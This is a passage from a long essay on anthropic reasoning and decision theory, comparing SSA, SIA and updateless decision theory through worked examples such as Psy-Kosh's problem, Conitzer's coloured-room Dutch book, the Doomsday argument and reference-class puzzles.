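Finding the best plan is also NP-hard, as Tewolde and colleagues show, so no efficient method works for all such games unless a large family of apparently difficult problems turns out to be easy. UDT faces this difficulty too, because it requires the agent to follow the best plan but doesn't make that plan easier to calculate.

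In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer found that CDT with a thirder's credences always reaches the best plan in games with additive payoffs, where each decision adds its own amount to the total whatever the player does elsewhere. A halfer who uses CDT sometimes fails to reach the best plan in these games. The side bet in Psy-Kosh's problem is additive, but the main donation isn't, because the value of one decider's yea depends on what the others say.

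### Whether there are two questions

*Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory*, by Ape in the coat, proposes a simpler approach, which treats "was I picked?" and "what should the group do?" as separate questions with separate probabilities. In the marble problem, "I" refers to someone who could have drawn either colour, so drawing green is evidence for heads and raises that person's credence in heads to 90%. A "Decider" is by definition someone with a green marble. Since there is always a Decider, seeing green gives a Decider no evidence about the coin, and the probability stays at 50%. The same person should therefore use 90% for a private bet on the coin and 50% for the group's bet.

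The LessWrong user dadadarren also distinguishes the questions, holding that "I" refers to a first-person perspective that no outside description contains. On this view, someone who draws green should update to 90%, but a choice made for a group's combined benefit should use a probability that an outsider could state without the word "I".

Neal objected that this gives one person two probabilities for the same event. Ape in the coat replied that the probabilities depend on different conditions, "this person sees green" and "some person sees green". That seems right, and both probabilities are correct by ordinary probability theory. But a person holding a green marble knows both conditions are true, and the usual rule is to use the more specific evidence. The proposal therefore needs a reason to set that evidence aside when the group shares the stakes.

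Whether the stakes are private or shared can't be the reason. Neal pointed out that if you drew green and found a way to force everyone to take the bet, you should do so for the group's sake. If you alone could do this, the plan "force the bet if I draw green" would be worth 9/20 × $12 − 1/20 × $52 = +$2.80 to the group, so the 90% gives the right answer to a question about what the group should do. If everyone with a green marble had the same power and used it, the value would return to −$20, because others would force the bet even when you drew red.

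The side bet in the ten-person problem also causes trouble. It looks like a group question because the charity receives the money, but a decider who uses 50% and considers one bet gets 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $50 = −$20 and refuses. To reach the correct +$20, they must also count all nine bets on tails. So a decider can't use the 50% probability without also deciding how to count the effects.

A reader of Neal's post asked what would happen if a single yes were enough for the group's bet to go ahead. Using the Decider's 50% would lead everybody to refuse, since the bet is worth −$20 at those odds. But if each person with a green marble says yes about 4.5% of the time, somebody says yes in 56% of the heads cases and only 9% of the tails cases, which makes the plan worth about $1.09. Ape in the coat accepted that randomizing was better in this case. It makes the bet more likely to go ahead when there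 are more deciders, even though none of them knows how many there are, and a single probability for "the Decider" leaves out this effect.

The proposal also assumes that the group acts as one. Suppose you have a green marble, the original rule requires everyone with green to agree, and you are certain that the others will say yes whatever you do. With a Decider's credence of 50%, the bet is worth −$20, so you would refuse. But Neal showed that the group loses less on average if you plan to agree than if you plan to refuse. You should therefore use a credence of 90% and say yes on behalf of the group.

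## Learning one's own index number

Several of these repairs work only if everyone who decides has the same evidence. People who each learn their own index number have different evidence, even when the numbers have nothing to do with the stakes.

The machine creates one person if a fair coin lands heads and ten if it lands tails. Suppose it also numbers them, so that heads produces only number 1 and tails produces numbers 1 to 10. You wake in the dark, and when the lights come on you see a 1 on your door.

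Seeing the 1 has the same effect as seeing the black beard in the earlier version of this case. Under SSA, your credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 10/11 with the broad reference class and stays at 1/2 with the minimal one. Under SIA, it rises from 1/11 to 1/2.

| What you know | Credence in heads: SIA | SSA, broad class | SSA, minimal class | Worlds where your choice has effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
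| You woke | 1/11 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Both |
| You are number 1 | 1/2 | 10/11 | 1/2 | Both |
| You are number 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tails only |

An updateless agent gives each world a weight of 1/2 throughout. When it sees the 1, it considers only what would happen on heads and on tails if number 1 took a given action. Suppose number 1 can take a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $5 on tails. At a credence of 10/11 in heads, the bet has an expected value of about $0.45. With the original weights, it loses $2 on average, so the updateless agent refuses it.

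The agent still uses its number. Suppose instead that the machine offers everyone a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $8 on heads, and that they all care about their total winnings. If nobody knows their number, the plan "accept" is worth 1/2 × 10 × $1 − 1/2 × $8 = $1, so they should accept. If they do know their numbers, the plan can depend on the number. Number 1's acceptance is worth 1/2 × $1 − 1/2 × $8 = −$3.50, so number 1 should refuse. Number 7's is worth 1/2 × $1 = $0.50, since there is no number 7 on heads to lose $8. The best plan is for number 1 to refuse and the rest to accept, which is worth $4.50 instead of $1.

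Number 7 therefore bets like someone who is certain of tails, although the updateless agent still gives heads a weight of 1/2. Their bets differ only if something on heads depends on what number 7 would have done. If a predictor took $3 from number 1 on heads whenever a number 7 would have accepted the bet, number 7's acceptance would be worth $0.50 − $1.50 = −$1. The updateless agent would then refuse a bet that it was sure to win, as in the counterfactual mugging.

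### The Doomsday argument

SSA's move from 1/2 to 10/11 is a small version of the Doomsday argument, which Armstrong traces to Carter and McCrea in 1983. The full argument applies this reasoning to your birth rank among all humans ever born. Suppose you are roughly the 100-billionth human, and humanity will either die out after 200 billion births or last for 200 trillion. Based on everything you know about wars, asteroids and so on, you give early extinction a probability of 1%.

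Under SSA with all humans in the reference class, your chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 divided by the number of humans who ever live. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times as likely if humanity dies out early. Learning your rank raises the probability of early extinction from 1% to 91% (odds of 1:99 to 1,000:99), even without new evidence about wars or asteroids.

SIA cancels this shift. It first multiplies the odds of the longer future by 1,000, because that future contains 1,000 times as many people, and learning your birth rank then divides those odds by 1,000. The probability of early extinction returns to 1%.

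An updateless agent asks what the 100-billionth human's choice would bring about under each hypothesis. That human exists under both, so the weights stay at 1% and 99%. The agent may still act as though they accepted the argument, because their values can produce the same behaviour. Armstrong shows this with a choice of two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated, equally probable event happens.

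In the miniature case, suppose tails means survival and a second fair coin determines whether the unrelated coupon pays. If number 1 cares about the total amount of money, each coupon is worth 50p. If number 1 cares about the average amount per person, the survival coupon is worth 1/2 × £1/10 = 5p, because it pays only when there are ten people to average over. The unrelated coupon is then worth 1/2 × (1/2 × £1 + 1/2 × £1/10) = 27.5p, or 5.5 times as much.

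An SSA reasoner who wants the money for themselves and gives tails a credence of 1/11 also values the unrelated coupon at 50p and the other at about 9p, a ratio of 5.5. Armstrong concludes that the apparent fear of doom here is a quirk of caring about averages. This explains the choice of coupon, but estimating the probability of extinction still requires choosing between SIA and SSA.

### Numbers in Psy-Kosh's problem

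In the Doomsday argument, your index number is evidence about how many people there are. In Psy-Kosh's problem there are ten people however the coin lands, so numbering them should not change what they do. But whether one way of avoiding the reversal works depends on whether they are numbered.

A decider who follows EDT and uses the minimal reference class can say nay, because the probability of tails stays at 1/2 as long as all the deciders have the same evidence.

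Now suppose the organizer pins a number on each of the ten people before tossing the coin. You are number 4, and the organizer tells you that you are a decider. Your evidence is "number 4 is a decider", so, as with person 4 earlier, your credence in tails rises to 0.9 even under the minimal class. If you assume that the other deciders will answer as you do, whatever their numbers, yea is again worth $910 and you should say it.

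The numbers don't affect the coin or the donation, and nobody's answer depends on them, yet the advice has changed from "nay" to "yea". The change is also gradual. Suppose the organizer instead hands out coloured badges, with the same number of people wearing each colour.

| Different badges among the ten people | Chance that somebody with your badge is a decider: heads | Tails | Credence in tails, minimal class | Value of a joint yea |
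|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | $550 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | $700 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1 | 5/6 | $850 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | $910 |

With two colours, yea and nay have the same expected value of $700, and any finer division favours yea. But whatever colours the deciders wore, the charity would still receive an average of $550 if they always said yea and $700 if they always said nay.

This is a problem for using the minimal class to rescue EDT, because only perfect copies in identical surroundings have exactly the same evidence. Real people have different names and memories, and they sit in different rooms, so the rescue fails for the ten people in the original story unless they have a reason to treat these differences as irrelevant. UDT needs no such reason, because Benja's model already let the plan specify each person's answer separately, and nay was still the best answer.

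### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Conitzer turned this sort of difference into a sure loss, using a version of Sleeping Beauty in which she always wakes twice and forgets the first waking. Two fair coins, tossed before the experiment, determine the colours of her rooms. The first determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and the second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. When she wakes, she sees the room's colour but doesn't know the day.

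On Sunday, before the experiment, a bookie sells her a bet that gains 22 if the second coin lands "grey" and loses 20 if it lands "opposite". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, the bookie offers another bet, which gains 9 on "opposite" and loses 24 on "grey". The bookie offers nothing in a grey room. Each of the four possible worlds has a probability of 1/4.

| Monday's room | Tuesday's room | Sunday bet | Monday bet | Tuesday bet | Total |
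|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | none | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9 | +9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +9 | +9 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | none | −2 |

Beauty takes the Sunday bet because it is worth 1 on average. If she then wakes in a white room, she can rule out the world in the last row, where no room is white. Three equally likely worlds remain, each with one white room. Thirders and halfers agree on this, so both assign "opposite" a credence of 2/3.

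If she follows EDT, she concludes that she would make the same choice in a black room, because the two colours are symmetrical. Accepting is then worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4, so she accepts. She also accepts in a black room, for the same reason, and she loses 2 whatever happens. If she follows CDT, she counts only the present bet, which is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and refuses. Beforehand, a plan to accept in both rooms is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, so UDT also recommends refusing.

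Beauty miscounts the bets in black rooms. Three worlds have a black room, and the bet offered there wins in two of them. It loses only in the third, the world in the last row, which Beauty has just ruled out because she sees white walls. So she counts every black-room bet that wins and leaves out the one that loses. The minimal reference class doesn't help, because it rules out worlds in which nobody sees white.

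She could avoid this by choosing a different reference class. If it included wakings in white and black rooms but not in grey ones, SSA would put her credence in "grey" at 1/2, and the bet would again be worth −3. Conitzer thinks leaving out the grey rooms would be hard to justify without mentioning that the bookie offers no bets there, and finds it hard to accept that a credence should depend on the details of a bet.

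Conitzer points out that, by the result about additive games in the previous section, a thirder who follows CDT is also safe from this kind of Dutch book. The result applies only if she knows beforehand which bets she will face and remembers them, the bets don't change when she wakes, and she faces the same bet whenever she has the same information.

The problem doesn't depend on amnesia. In another version, there are two Beauties, called White and Black. White wakes whenever the original Beauty would have woken in a white room, and Black whenever she would have woken in a black one. They wake at the same time in separate rooms, with a chance of 1/4 that only White wakes, 1/4 that only Black does and 1/2 that both do. They can't communicate, and both want to maximize the balance of a joint account. Each calculates a gain of 4 from accepting, and the account loses 2 every time. (The bets on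 two mathematical proofs described in the previous section have the same structure.)

Conitzer is more cautious about this version because it is less clear that two people are irrational if a bookie can exploit them together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two rational players can reach an outcome that both dislike. But those players have different goals, while White and Black want the same thing.

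Lukas Finnveden concluded from Conitzer's result that EDT shouldn't be combined with any updating on empirical evidence, not even ruling out worlds that contain nobody in one's position. (He was less sure about updating on mathematical proofs.) Christiano had suggested that it was harmless to exclude worlds where one's decision has no effects. This changes no choices, because an excluded world would have added the same amount to the value of every option. In Conitzer's case, it would also keep the world in the last row, because in that world Beauty's choice in a white room is linked to her choice in the black room. Finnveden replied that an update that changes no choices might as well be left out.

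*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If the minimal class also leads to sure losses, then avoiding such losses can't be a reason to prefer it to SIA or broad-class SSA. This is a good reply to someone who defends the minimal class on those grounds, but it doesn't apply to Finnveden, who recommends keeping the original weights rather than updating them by a more modest rule.

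### Whether different labels break the link

These arguments assume that people with different labels make linked decisions. A follower of EDT could deny this and hold that their choice is evidence only about people with exactly the same information. Number 4 would then learn nothing about number 5's answer from their own, and Beauty's choice in a white room would tell her nothing about her choice in black rooms. She would value the bet at −2, as a follower of CDT would, and refuse it.

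Conitzer accepts that this avoids the Dutch book but finds it implausible. If you see Kim being kind to someone who happens to be standing on the left, you become more confident that Kim would be kind to people on the left. It would be absurd not to become more confident about people on the right as well, unless you had a special reason, such as knowing that Kim is hard of hearing in one ear. The Dutch book has to work in only some cases to show that something is wrong with the theory. A brain scan showing that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain to decide in white and black rooms would break the link between her decisions in the two rooms, but the example could instead include a scan showing that the colour of the room has no influence on her decisions.

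The link needn't be perfect either. Let *c* be the amount by which accepting in a white room raises the probability that Beauty accepts in a black one. Accepting rather than refusing is then worth

2/3 × (9 + 9*c*) − 1/3 × 24 = 6*c* − 2

which is positive whenever *c* is greater than 1/3. If she is 99% sure of making the same choice in both rooms, *c* is 0.98 and she still values the bet at 3.88.

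The numbered version of Psy-Kosh's problem requires a much stronger link between the deciders' answers, because a single dissenter is enough to lose the donation. Suppose you are number 4 and believe that the other deciders will match your answer with probability *r*, and will otherwise all say nay whatever you do. At a 90% credence in tails, yea is worth $900*r* + $10 and nay is worth $700, so yea is better only if *r* is above about 77%. Ten strangers might well doubt that their answers are so closely linked, so number 4 could follow EDT, update to 90% and still say nay.

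Armstrong's test for accepting a link is whether it is self-confirming, meaning that it comes true whenever the people concerned believe in it. If two people with the same goals and methods believe that they will make the same choice, they reason alike and make the same choice. They would also reason alike if they both believed that they would make opposite choices, so that belief would be false. A number on a door doesn't stop the first belief from coming true. A difference in values can, but only where it affects the choice. In one of Armstrong's examples, each of two Beauties has a 50% chance of finding a coupon attractive enough to pay 5p extra for it. They can still rely on making the same choice at any price low enough for both to buy or high enough for both to refuse, but not in the 5p range between.

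This supports the link between numbered deciders, but it isn't conclusive. As Armstrong points out, the belief that "we will each choose as though our decisions were independent" is also self-confirming, and followers of CDT in effect hold it. An EDT agent who limits the link to people with identical evidence therefore has a coherent position. But such an agent can no longer count on a group of numbered people to find the best plan together. If they all expect one another to say yea, each will say it, and the charity will receive $550 on average.

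The objection thus defends EDT against the argument about numbers in many realistic groups, where people differ in more than their labels. It does little to defend EDT in cases involving copies, or one person's decisions on different days, because these may differ only in a colour or number that nobody thinks relevant.

### Two copies who must answer differently

People sometimes need index numbers to coordinate, so ignoring them altogether would be a mistake. Dai discovered this through a flaw in the first version of UDT, described in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

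An experimenter makes two copies of an agent, tells one "1" and the other "2", and asks each to choose A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. The copies can't communicate, and each wants the highest total.

In Dai's first theory, the agent looks for the best output for the input it has received, and for that input alone. For the copy that was told "1", the result of answering A depends on what the same program returns on input "2", which the copy hasn't settled. A and B are both worth $0 if it assumes that the other copy will give the same answer, and both worth $10 on average if it treats the other copy's answer as a coin toss, so they tie either way. The second copy reaches the same tie, and if the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and get nothing.

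According to a passage quoted in *UDT1.01*, the first post in a series on turning UDT into a workable algorithm, Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would automatically produce the best overall strategy. The post compares the agent in its different situations to several players with the same goal, who can still get stuck in an arrangement that none of them can improve alone, even when a better one exists.

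Dai's repair, called UDT1.1, has the agent choose a complete map from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, the expected utility of a map *f* is

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

As in the first theory's formula, U(E) is the value of a history E, but M(*f*, E) is now the probability of that history if the agent carries out the whole map *f*. The agent finds the map *f*\* with the highest expected utility, and only then looks at its input X and returns *f*\*(X).

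In the game of differing answers there are four maps.

| Answer on "1" | Answer on "2" | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps tie for first place, but this is harmless. The calculation doesn't involve the copy's number, so both copies perform it identically and break the tie the same way. If they choose the first of the two in alphabetical order, the copy told "1" answers A, the copy told "2" answers B, and they collect $20. Without numbers, they could do no better than toss coins, for an average of $10.

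UDT1.1 succeeds here without relying on what each copy happens to assume about the other. One defender of the first theory pointed out that it could also succeed, if copy 1 assumed that copy 2 would answer B and copy 2 assumed that copy 1 would answer A. The theory permits these assumptions because it doesn't specify how the agent arrives at them. Critics replied that this was choosing the assumptions to fit the desired result.

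Another game shows that the flaw lies in how the agent handles its observations, not in a general failure to cooperate. An experimenter separately tells Alice and Bob which of two buttons to press, and the instructions may differ. They win $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does, and nothing otherwise. If Alice is told to press button 1, she can't work out what follows from "everyone who was told to press 1 obeys", because Bob may have been told to press 2. Under UDT1.1, she compares whole maps from instructions to buttons. "Do as you are told" is worth $500 each, while "always press 1" is worth 1/4 × $500 + 1/2 × $100 = $175 each if the instructions are independent and random.

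The repair makes the calculation much longer. Suppose an agent acts five times, starting before its first observation, with two possible observations and two possible actions at each step. It can face 31 observation histories, so it has 2³¹ maps from histories to actions to compare, or about 2 billion. One more step raises this to 2⁶³, or about 9 quintillion. *UDT1.01* argues that there is no general shortcut, because for any map one can invent an environment that rewards that map and punishes every other.

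UDT1.1 also requires a distinction between the input and the program that receives it. One critic objected that an agent who has already seen the number 1 can't choose what to do on seeing 2. The reply was that the agent stores the number unread, chooses the map, and then looks, so both copies choose the same map. Both sides agreed that the input is only what the agent hasn't yet processed, and that whatever it already knows is part of the program. If the experimenter had built the numbers into the copies from the start, the copies would be running different programs, and each would need some further reason to expect the other to choose the same map.

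## Whether updatelessness escapes the reference-class problem

Updateless decision theory may only replace the question of which observers are like you with the question of whose decisions are linked to yours. Under SSA, you treat yourself as a random draw from a class of observers, so you have to know who belongs to the class, and supporters of SSA have never agreed on a rule for this. The formulas of updateless decision theory mention no reference class, but under UDT1.1 an agent can work out the best map only if it knows which other agents will choose the same one.

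### One coin and two credences

Carlsmith illustrates SSA's gap with a thought experiment. A machine creates one person in a white room if a fair coin lands heads, and two people in separate white rooms if it lands tails. Either way, a million chimpanzees live in a distant jungle. You wake in a white room and know all this.

If the reference class contains only people, everyone in it is in a white room however the coin landed, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2. If it contains all conscious animals, including the million chimpanzees, the share in white rooms is 1/1,000,001 on heads and 2/1,000,002 on tails. The share on tails is almost exactly twice the share on heads, so your credence in heads falls to about 1/3. Both classes are reasonable, and the chimpanzees have nothing to do with the coin.

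Two people with the same priors and evidence can even disagree permanently. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, a LessWrong post, gives an example in which only one sex will exist in the future. A man whose reference class contains only men should expect the survivors to be women, because a long male future would make him a tiny part of his class. For the same reason, a woman whose class contains only women should expect the survivors to be men.

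### Why the smallest class is too small

The minimal class, which contains only observers with exactly your evidence, has a clear boundary. In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom grants that it is neat and not arbitrary but rejects it because of what it implies in a very large world.

Suppose that on one theory the radiation left over from the early universe is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and on another it is 3.1. The universe is so large that, on either theory, some observers get the wrong figure through faulty instruments or delusions. Our instruments show 2.7. Under SSA with the minimal class, this reading can't favour either theory, because both imply that somebody sees it. In a large enough universe, almost no observation would then count for or against a theory.

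With a wider class, evidence counts again. If 999 observers in 1,000 get the right figure, the share who see 2.7 is 999/1,000 on the first theory and 1/1,000 on the second, so the reading favours the first by 999 to 1. Bostrom makes the same point with three rooms. On one theory, two rooms hold men with black beards and one holds a man with a white beard, and on the other theory the numbers are reversed. If your beard is black, your credence in the first theory should surely rise from 1/2 to 2/3, but with the minimal class it stays at 1/2.

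The widest class also has a problem, since it leads to the Doomsday argument. Bostrom therefore suggests that your class may change with what you know. Suppose a machine makes a black-bearded man and a white-bearded man if a fair coin lands heads, and only a black-bearded man if it lands tails. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light, and each hour counts as one observer-moment. If all these moments belong to one class, a man knows his beard is black in one of the four moments on heads and one of the two on tails, so a man who sees his black beard should give heads a credence of 1/3. If his class narrows, once he sees his beard, to moments in which a man knows his beard is black, he can stay at 1/2. Bostrom regards the narrower class as permissible but not required.

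Carlsmith objects that this narrow class fails for the same reason as the minimal one. Suppose a million people exist however the coin lands. If it lands heads, all of them wear red jackets, but if it lands tails, only one does. If you see that your jacket is red, you should be almost certain of heads, as Bostrom's own large-world argument requires. But if the reference class includes only people who know their jackets are red, your credence in heads stays at 1/2. To get the desired answer in both cases, you would need a narrow class for the beards and a wide one for the jackets, although the cases are nearly the same.

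SSA doesn't rule out absurd reference classes, such as Carlsmith's example of himself, Winston Churchill and the pigs from the film *Babe*. Even someone who chooses the class of all observers needs a reason for leaving out rocks and electrons. Bostrom expects the choice to remain partly subjective, and compares it to choosing a prior, on which reasonable people can also differ. Carlsmith thinks this comparison helps, but counts a second subjective ingredient as a disadvantage, especially when nobody can say what it represents.

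### Attempts to make the choice harmless

SIA gives the same answer for any reference class that includes everyone who could have had your evidence, because the size of the class cancels out, as Neal showed in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). In the chimpanzee case, multiplying the size of the class by the share in white rooms gives 1,000,001 × 1/1,000,001 = 1 for heads and 1,000,002 × 2/1,000,002 = 2 for tails, so your credence in heads is 1/3 with or without the chimpanzees.

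SIA still has odd consequences despite this independence. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* describes an experimenter who duplicates someone immediately if a coin landed tails, or after a minute if it landed heads. During that minute there are two copies if the coin landed tails and one if it landed heads, so each gives tails odds of 2 to 1. Afterwards there are two copies either way, and the odds return to even. Everyone involved can therefore predict how their credence about a past coin toss will change.

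Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, tries to repair SSA's reference class instead. He proposes including exactly those observers you could be, given your background information. The rule is principled, but applying it requires first separating background information from evidence. If the reading of 2.7 degrees counts as evidence, the class includes people with other readings and you can learn from yours, but if it counts as background, the class excludes them and you learn nothing from it.

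Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion as long as the class is large enough. Their example is Alice, who was born in Wales but has spent her life in a cell and never learned the population of any country. If her class is everyone in Wales and the USA, her birthplace is evidence that the Welsh are a large share of that total. If she initially considered every share equally likely, her credence that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If the class is instead everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, her birthplace is evidence about the Welsh share of a bigger total. That share is the British share of the total multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain, so Brewer and colleagues conclude that the wider class only expresses the same information in different quantities.

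Their method gives the chimpanzee case the same two answers as SSA, 1/2 and 1/3. Adding more animals would leave the second answer close to 1/3, which fits the claim about large classes. But this depends on the number of animals being the same on heads and tails. If the million chimpanzees existed only on heads, including them would reduce your credence in heads from 1/2 to about one in a million.

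### Learning in a large world without a class

An updateless agent doesn't ask which set of observers it was drawn from. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, a version of UDT for these problems, uses only the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, the agents' preferences and the links between their decisions. Armstrong points out that SIA and SSA both break down if there are infinitely many observers. His theory still works then if the agents' utilities are bounded.

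Even in a very large world, an updateless agent can make its choices depend on the evidence. Suppose one theory says the temperature of the radiation is 2.7 degrees and another says it is 3.1. Each theory has a weight of 1/2, there are a million civilizations on either theory, and 999 instruments in 1,000 are right. Each civilization can start a project that gains 1 unit of value if the temperature is 2.7 degrees and loses 100 if it is 3.1. The agent cares about the total value across all civilizations.

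The plan "start the project if the instrument shows 2.7" is worth

1/2 × 999,000 × 1 − 1/2 × 1,000 × 100 = +449,500

while "start it if the instrument shows 3.1" is worth

1/2 × 1,000 × 1 − 1/2 × 999,000 × 100 = −49,949,500

The best plan is therefore to trust the instrument. Starting the project on a reading of 2.7 is worthwhile as long as the possible loss is below 999 units, the same limit as for someone who has updated to odds of 999 to 1 and considers only their own project. The agent gets this result by counting how often its decision takes effect in each world.

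This weakens the practical side of Bostrom's argument. An EDT agent who uses the minimal class also counts all the projects, so makes the same choice while giving each theory a credence of 1/2. A CDT agent with that class counts one project, values it at 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 100 = −49.5, and never trusts any instrument. Bostrom's argument therefore shows that the minimal class is a poor guide to belief, but not that everyone who uses it must act as though evidence were worthless.

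The result depends on there being many separate projects whose values add up. If all the civilizations that saw 2.7 had to approve one shared project with the same stakes, the plan to approve it would be worth −49.5, and an updateless agent would refuse, as in Psy-Kosh's problem. The calculation also depends on the agent caring about distant civilizations, so the agent's values partly replace the reference class used in SSA.

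### Linked deciders as a new class

To count how often a decision takes effect, you have to know whose decision it is. A reader of *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* proposed replacing the reference class with the set of agents whose decisions are logically linked to yours. You would update only on the chance that at least one such agent exists, then give more importance to worlds that contain more of them, because you are deciding for them all.

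The same reader noticed that this raises the familiar question of whom to count. Suppose there are two copies of you. On heads, one faces choice A and the other faces choice B. On tails, both face the same choice, picked at random. When you face choice A, you know that someone was certain to face it on heads, but that there was only an even chance of anyone facing it on tails, so your credence in heads rises to 2/3. Facing choice B would have raised it to 2/3 as well, so you could have predicted the change. As a possible remedy, the reader suggested counting everyone who follows your decision theory instead of everyone who faces your exact choice. That restores the credence of 1/2, but it does so by widening the reference class.

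A fully updateless agent never makes this update, but it may still need to know who is following its plan, because that can determine which plan is best. In the ten-person version of Psy-Kosh's problem, suppose nine people reason as you do and the tenth will say yea whatever happens. If the nine say nay, the expected donation is $355, because when there are nine deciders, the tenth person is usually one of them and prevents agreement. If they say yea, it is $550. The nine should therefore say yea, although nay would be right if all ten followed the plan.

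### The red-jacket bet

DiGiovanni's red-jacket bet shows what can go wrong when the links are weak. On heads, one of ten people, chosen at random, is in red and can win the bet. On tails, all ten are in red and each of them who accepts loses $1. As calculated earlier, the bet is worth taking beforehand only if it pays more than $10 on heads. But suppose a follower of EDT uses the minimal class, and their choice settles the answers of only four of the other nine. They will accept any payout above $5. Links this weak are plausible even among people who go through the same deliberation, because unconscious differences may affect their choices.

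Suppose the bet pays $7. If all ten reason this way, they lose $10 between them on tails and gain $7 on heads, an average loss of $1.50. The error is the opposite of double counting. Keeping the probability at 1/2 leaves the number of people in red out of the credence, on the assumption that the links will account for it, but weak links account for only part of it.

A person who cares about everyone's money would accept if the payment on heads is above the amount in the table, which depends on how many of the other nine people's choices their own choice determines.

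| How the person decides | None of the nine | Four | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, with the probability of heads kept at 1/2 | $1 | $5 | $10 |
| EDT, after updating to 1/11 for heads | $10 | $50 | $100 |
| The plan that is best before the toss | $10 | $10 | $10 |

A fully updateless agent would refuse this bet. It gives weight to the heads worlds in which somebody else gets the red jacket, so it counts the people whose answers are linked to its own on both heads and tails. Suppose its choice settles its own answer and those of four others. Accepting then loses $5 on tails through those five people. On heads, the person in red is one of the five only half the time, so a payment of $7 is worth $3.50 on average. Accepting is therefore worth 1/2 × $3.50 − 1/2 × $5 = −$0.75. With any other number of linked people, both terms change by the same factor, and the break-even payment remains $10.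 DiGiovanni defines updateless EDT separately and directs the case at followers of EDT who choose act by act.

This defence works because the ten people exist before the toss and each has the same chance of getting the jacket. Suppose instead that a machine creates one person on heads and ten on tails, all in red. An updateless agent has to know how the person created on heads would be related to it. If the machine picks that person at random from the ten characters it would create on tails, the calculation is the same as before and the bet must pay more than $10. If the machine always creates this particular agent on heads, accepting brings the full $7 on heads and a loss of only $5 on tails, so this agent should accept. The answer depends on how the machine works, and the agent doesn't have to decide which observers resemble it enough to count.

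Weak links matter in Psy-Kosh's problem because one person's answer can change the value of another's. They don't make an updateless agent misjudge the red-jacket bet, where each person's winnings are separate.

### Whether linkage is a matter of fact

There is a strong case that linkage is less arbitrary than membership in a reference class. Armstrong defines a link between two agents as a restriction on the combinations of decisions they could reach. Whether the restriction holds depends on how the agents reason, and experiments can provide evidence about it. An organizer could vary the arguments deciders hear and record whether their answers change together. No experiment could show whether the chimpanzees belong in your reference class, because SSA's supporters would expect the same observations either way.

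Two people who each say nay 95% of the time for unrelated reasons will give matching answers 90.5% of the time, so frequent agreement doesn't show that their answers are linked. Linkage depends on whether the other person's answer would have been different if yours had been, and philosophers disagree about how to understand that question when neither answer causes the other. In replies to readers, DiGiovanni says that deliberating can tell you what similar physical systems will probably do, but sees no reason to think of yourself as the same agent as those systems. On this view linkage comes in degrees. A follower of UDT who instead thinks of a decision as the output of one algorithm has to say when two brains run the same algorithm, and brains aren't labelled with the algorithms they run.

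Bostrom met the same difficulty when considering how to choose a reference class. One of his ideas was to reason by whichever rule would give correct answers to the largest expected fraction of the observer-moments that apply it. Calculating that fraction requires knowing which observer-moments are applying the same rule, and he conceded that philosophers have long found this hard to define. Formal models can avoid the problem by stipulation. For instance, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* assigns credences to the situations and future actions of an agent's "dependants", whose connection with the agent's policy is specified in the decision problem.

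Links also depend partly on what the agents believe about them. Armstrong imagines a mystical brand that compels everyone who bears it to cooperate with the other bearers. A common ancestor of several agents would want them all to accept every such brand, though a follower of CDT would see no reason to accept one. Self-confirming links can have the same effect without magic. But there may be more than one such link, so the facts about how people reason don't always determine which link they should adopt. If their goals differ, they also need a way to divide the gains, and Armstrong admits that his theory is incomplete without one.

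The question of linkage therefore has a factual answer in central cases but an uncertain one in borderline cases. It is still a better question than SSA's, because a person who overestimates how many others will follow their plan has made a mistake that can show up in the results, while nobody has explained what a mistake about a reference class would be.

### Doubts about self-locating credences

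Some philosophers deny that there is a correct credence about which observer one is. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, separates two kinds of uncertainty. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, a physical process determined when you woke, and your credences should reflect it. If you know that somebody has made a perfect duplicate of you and wonder which of the two you are, no process placed you in one body rather than the other. Adlam calls the second kind pure self-locating uncertainty, and argues that reason doesn't require any particular credences about it.

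Adlam argues that giving each duplicate equal credence because you have no reason to favour either relies on a principle that is only a rule of thumb, even for ordinary events. You can describe the result of rolling a die as "1" or "not 1", but that doesn't give each a probability of 1/2. We give the six faces equal probability because of how dice are made and thrown. With duplicates, we can't appeal to such a process to decide how to divide up the possibilities.

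Practical success doesn't settle the matter either. In one of Adlam's examples, an experimenter replaces you with five sleeping copies, numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feeds each in proportion to its number for a year. When the copies wake, each bets on its own number before it can tell how heavy it is. If you want as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, which makes two of the five right. If you care about the copies in proportion to their mass, they should all bet on 10, because that copy has 10/18 of the total. Adlam concludes that in such cases the "best" credences only restate what one wanted to achieve.

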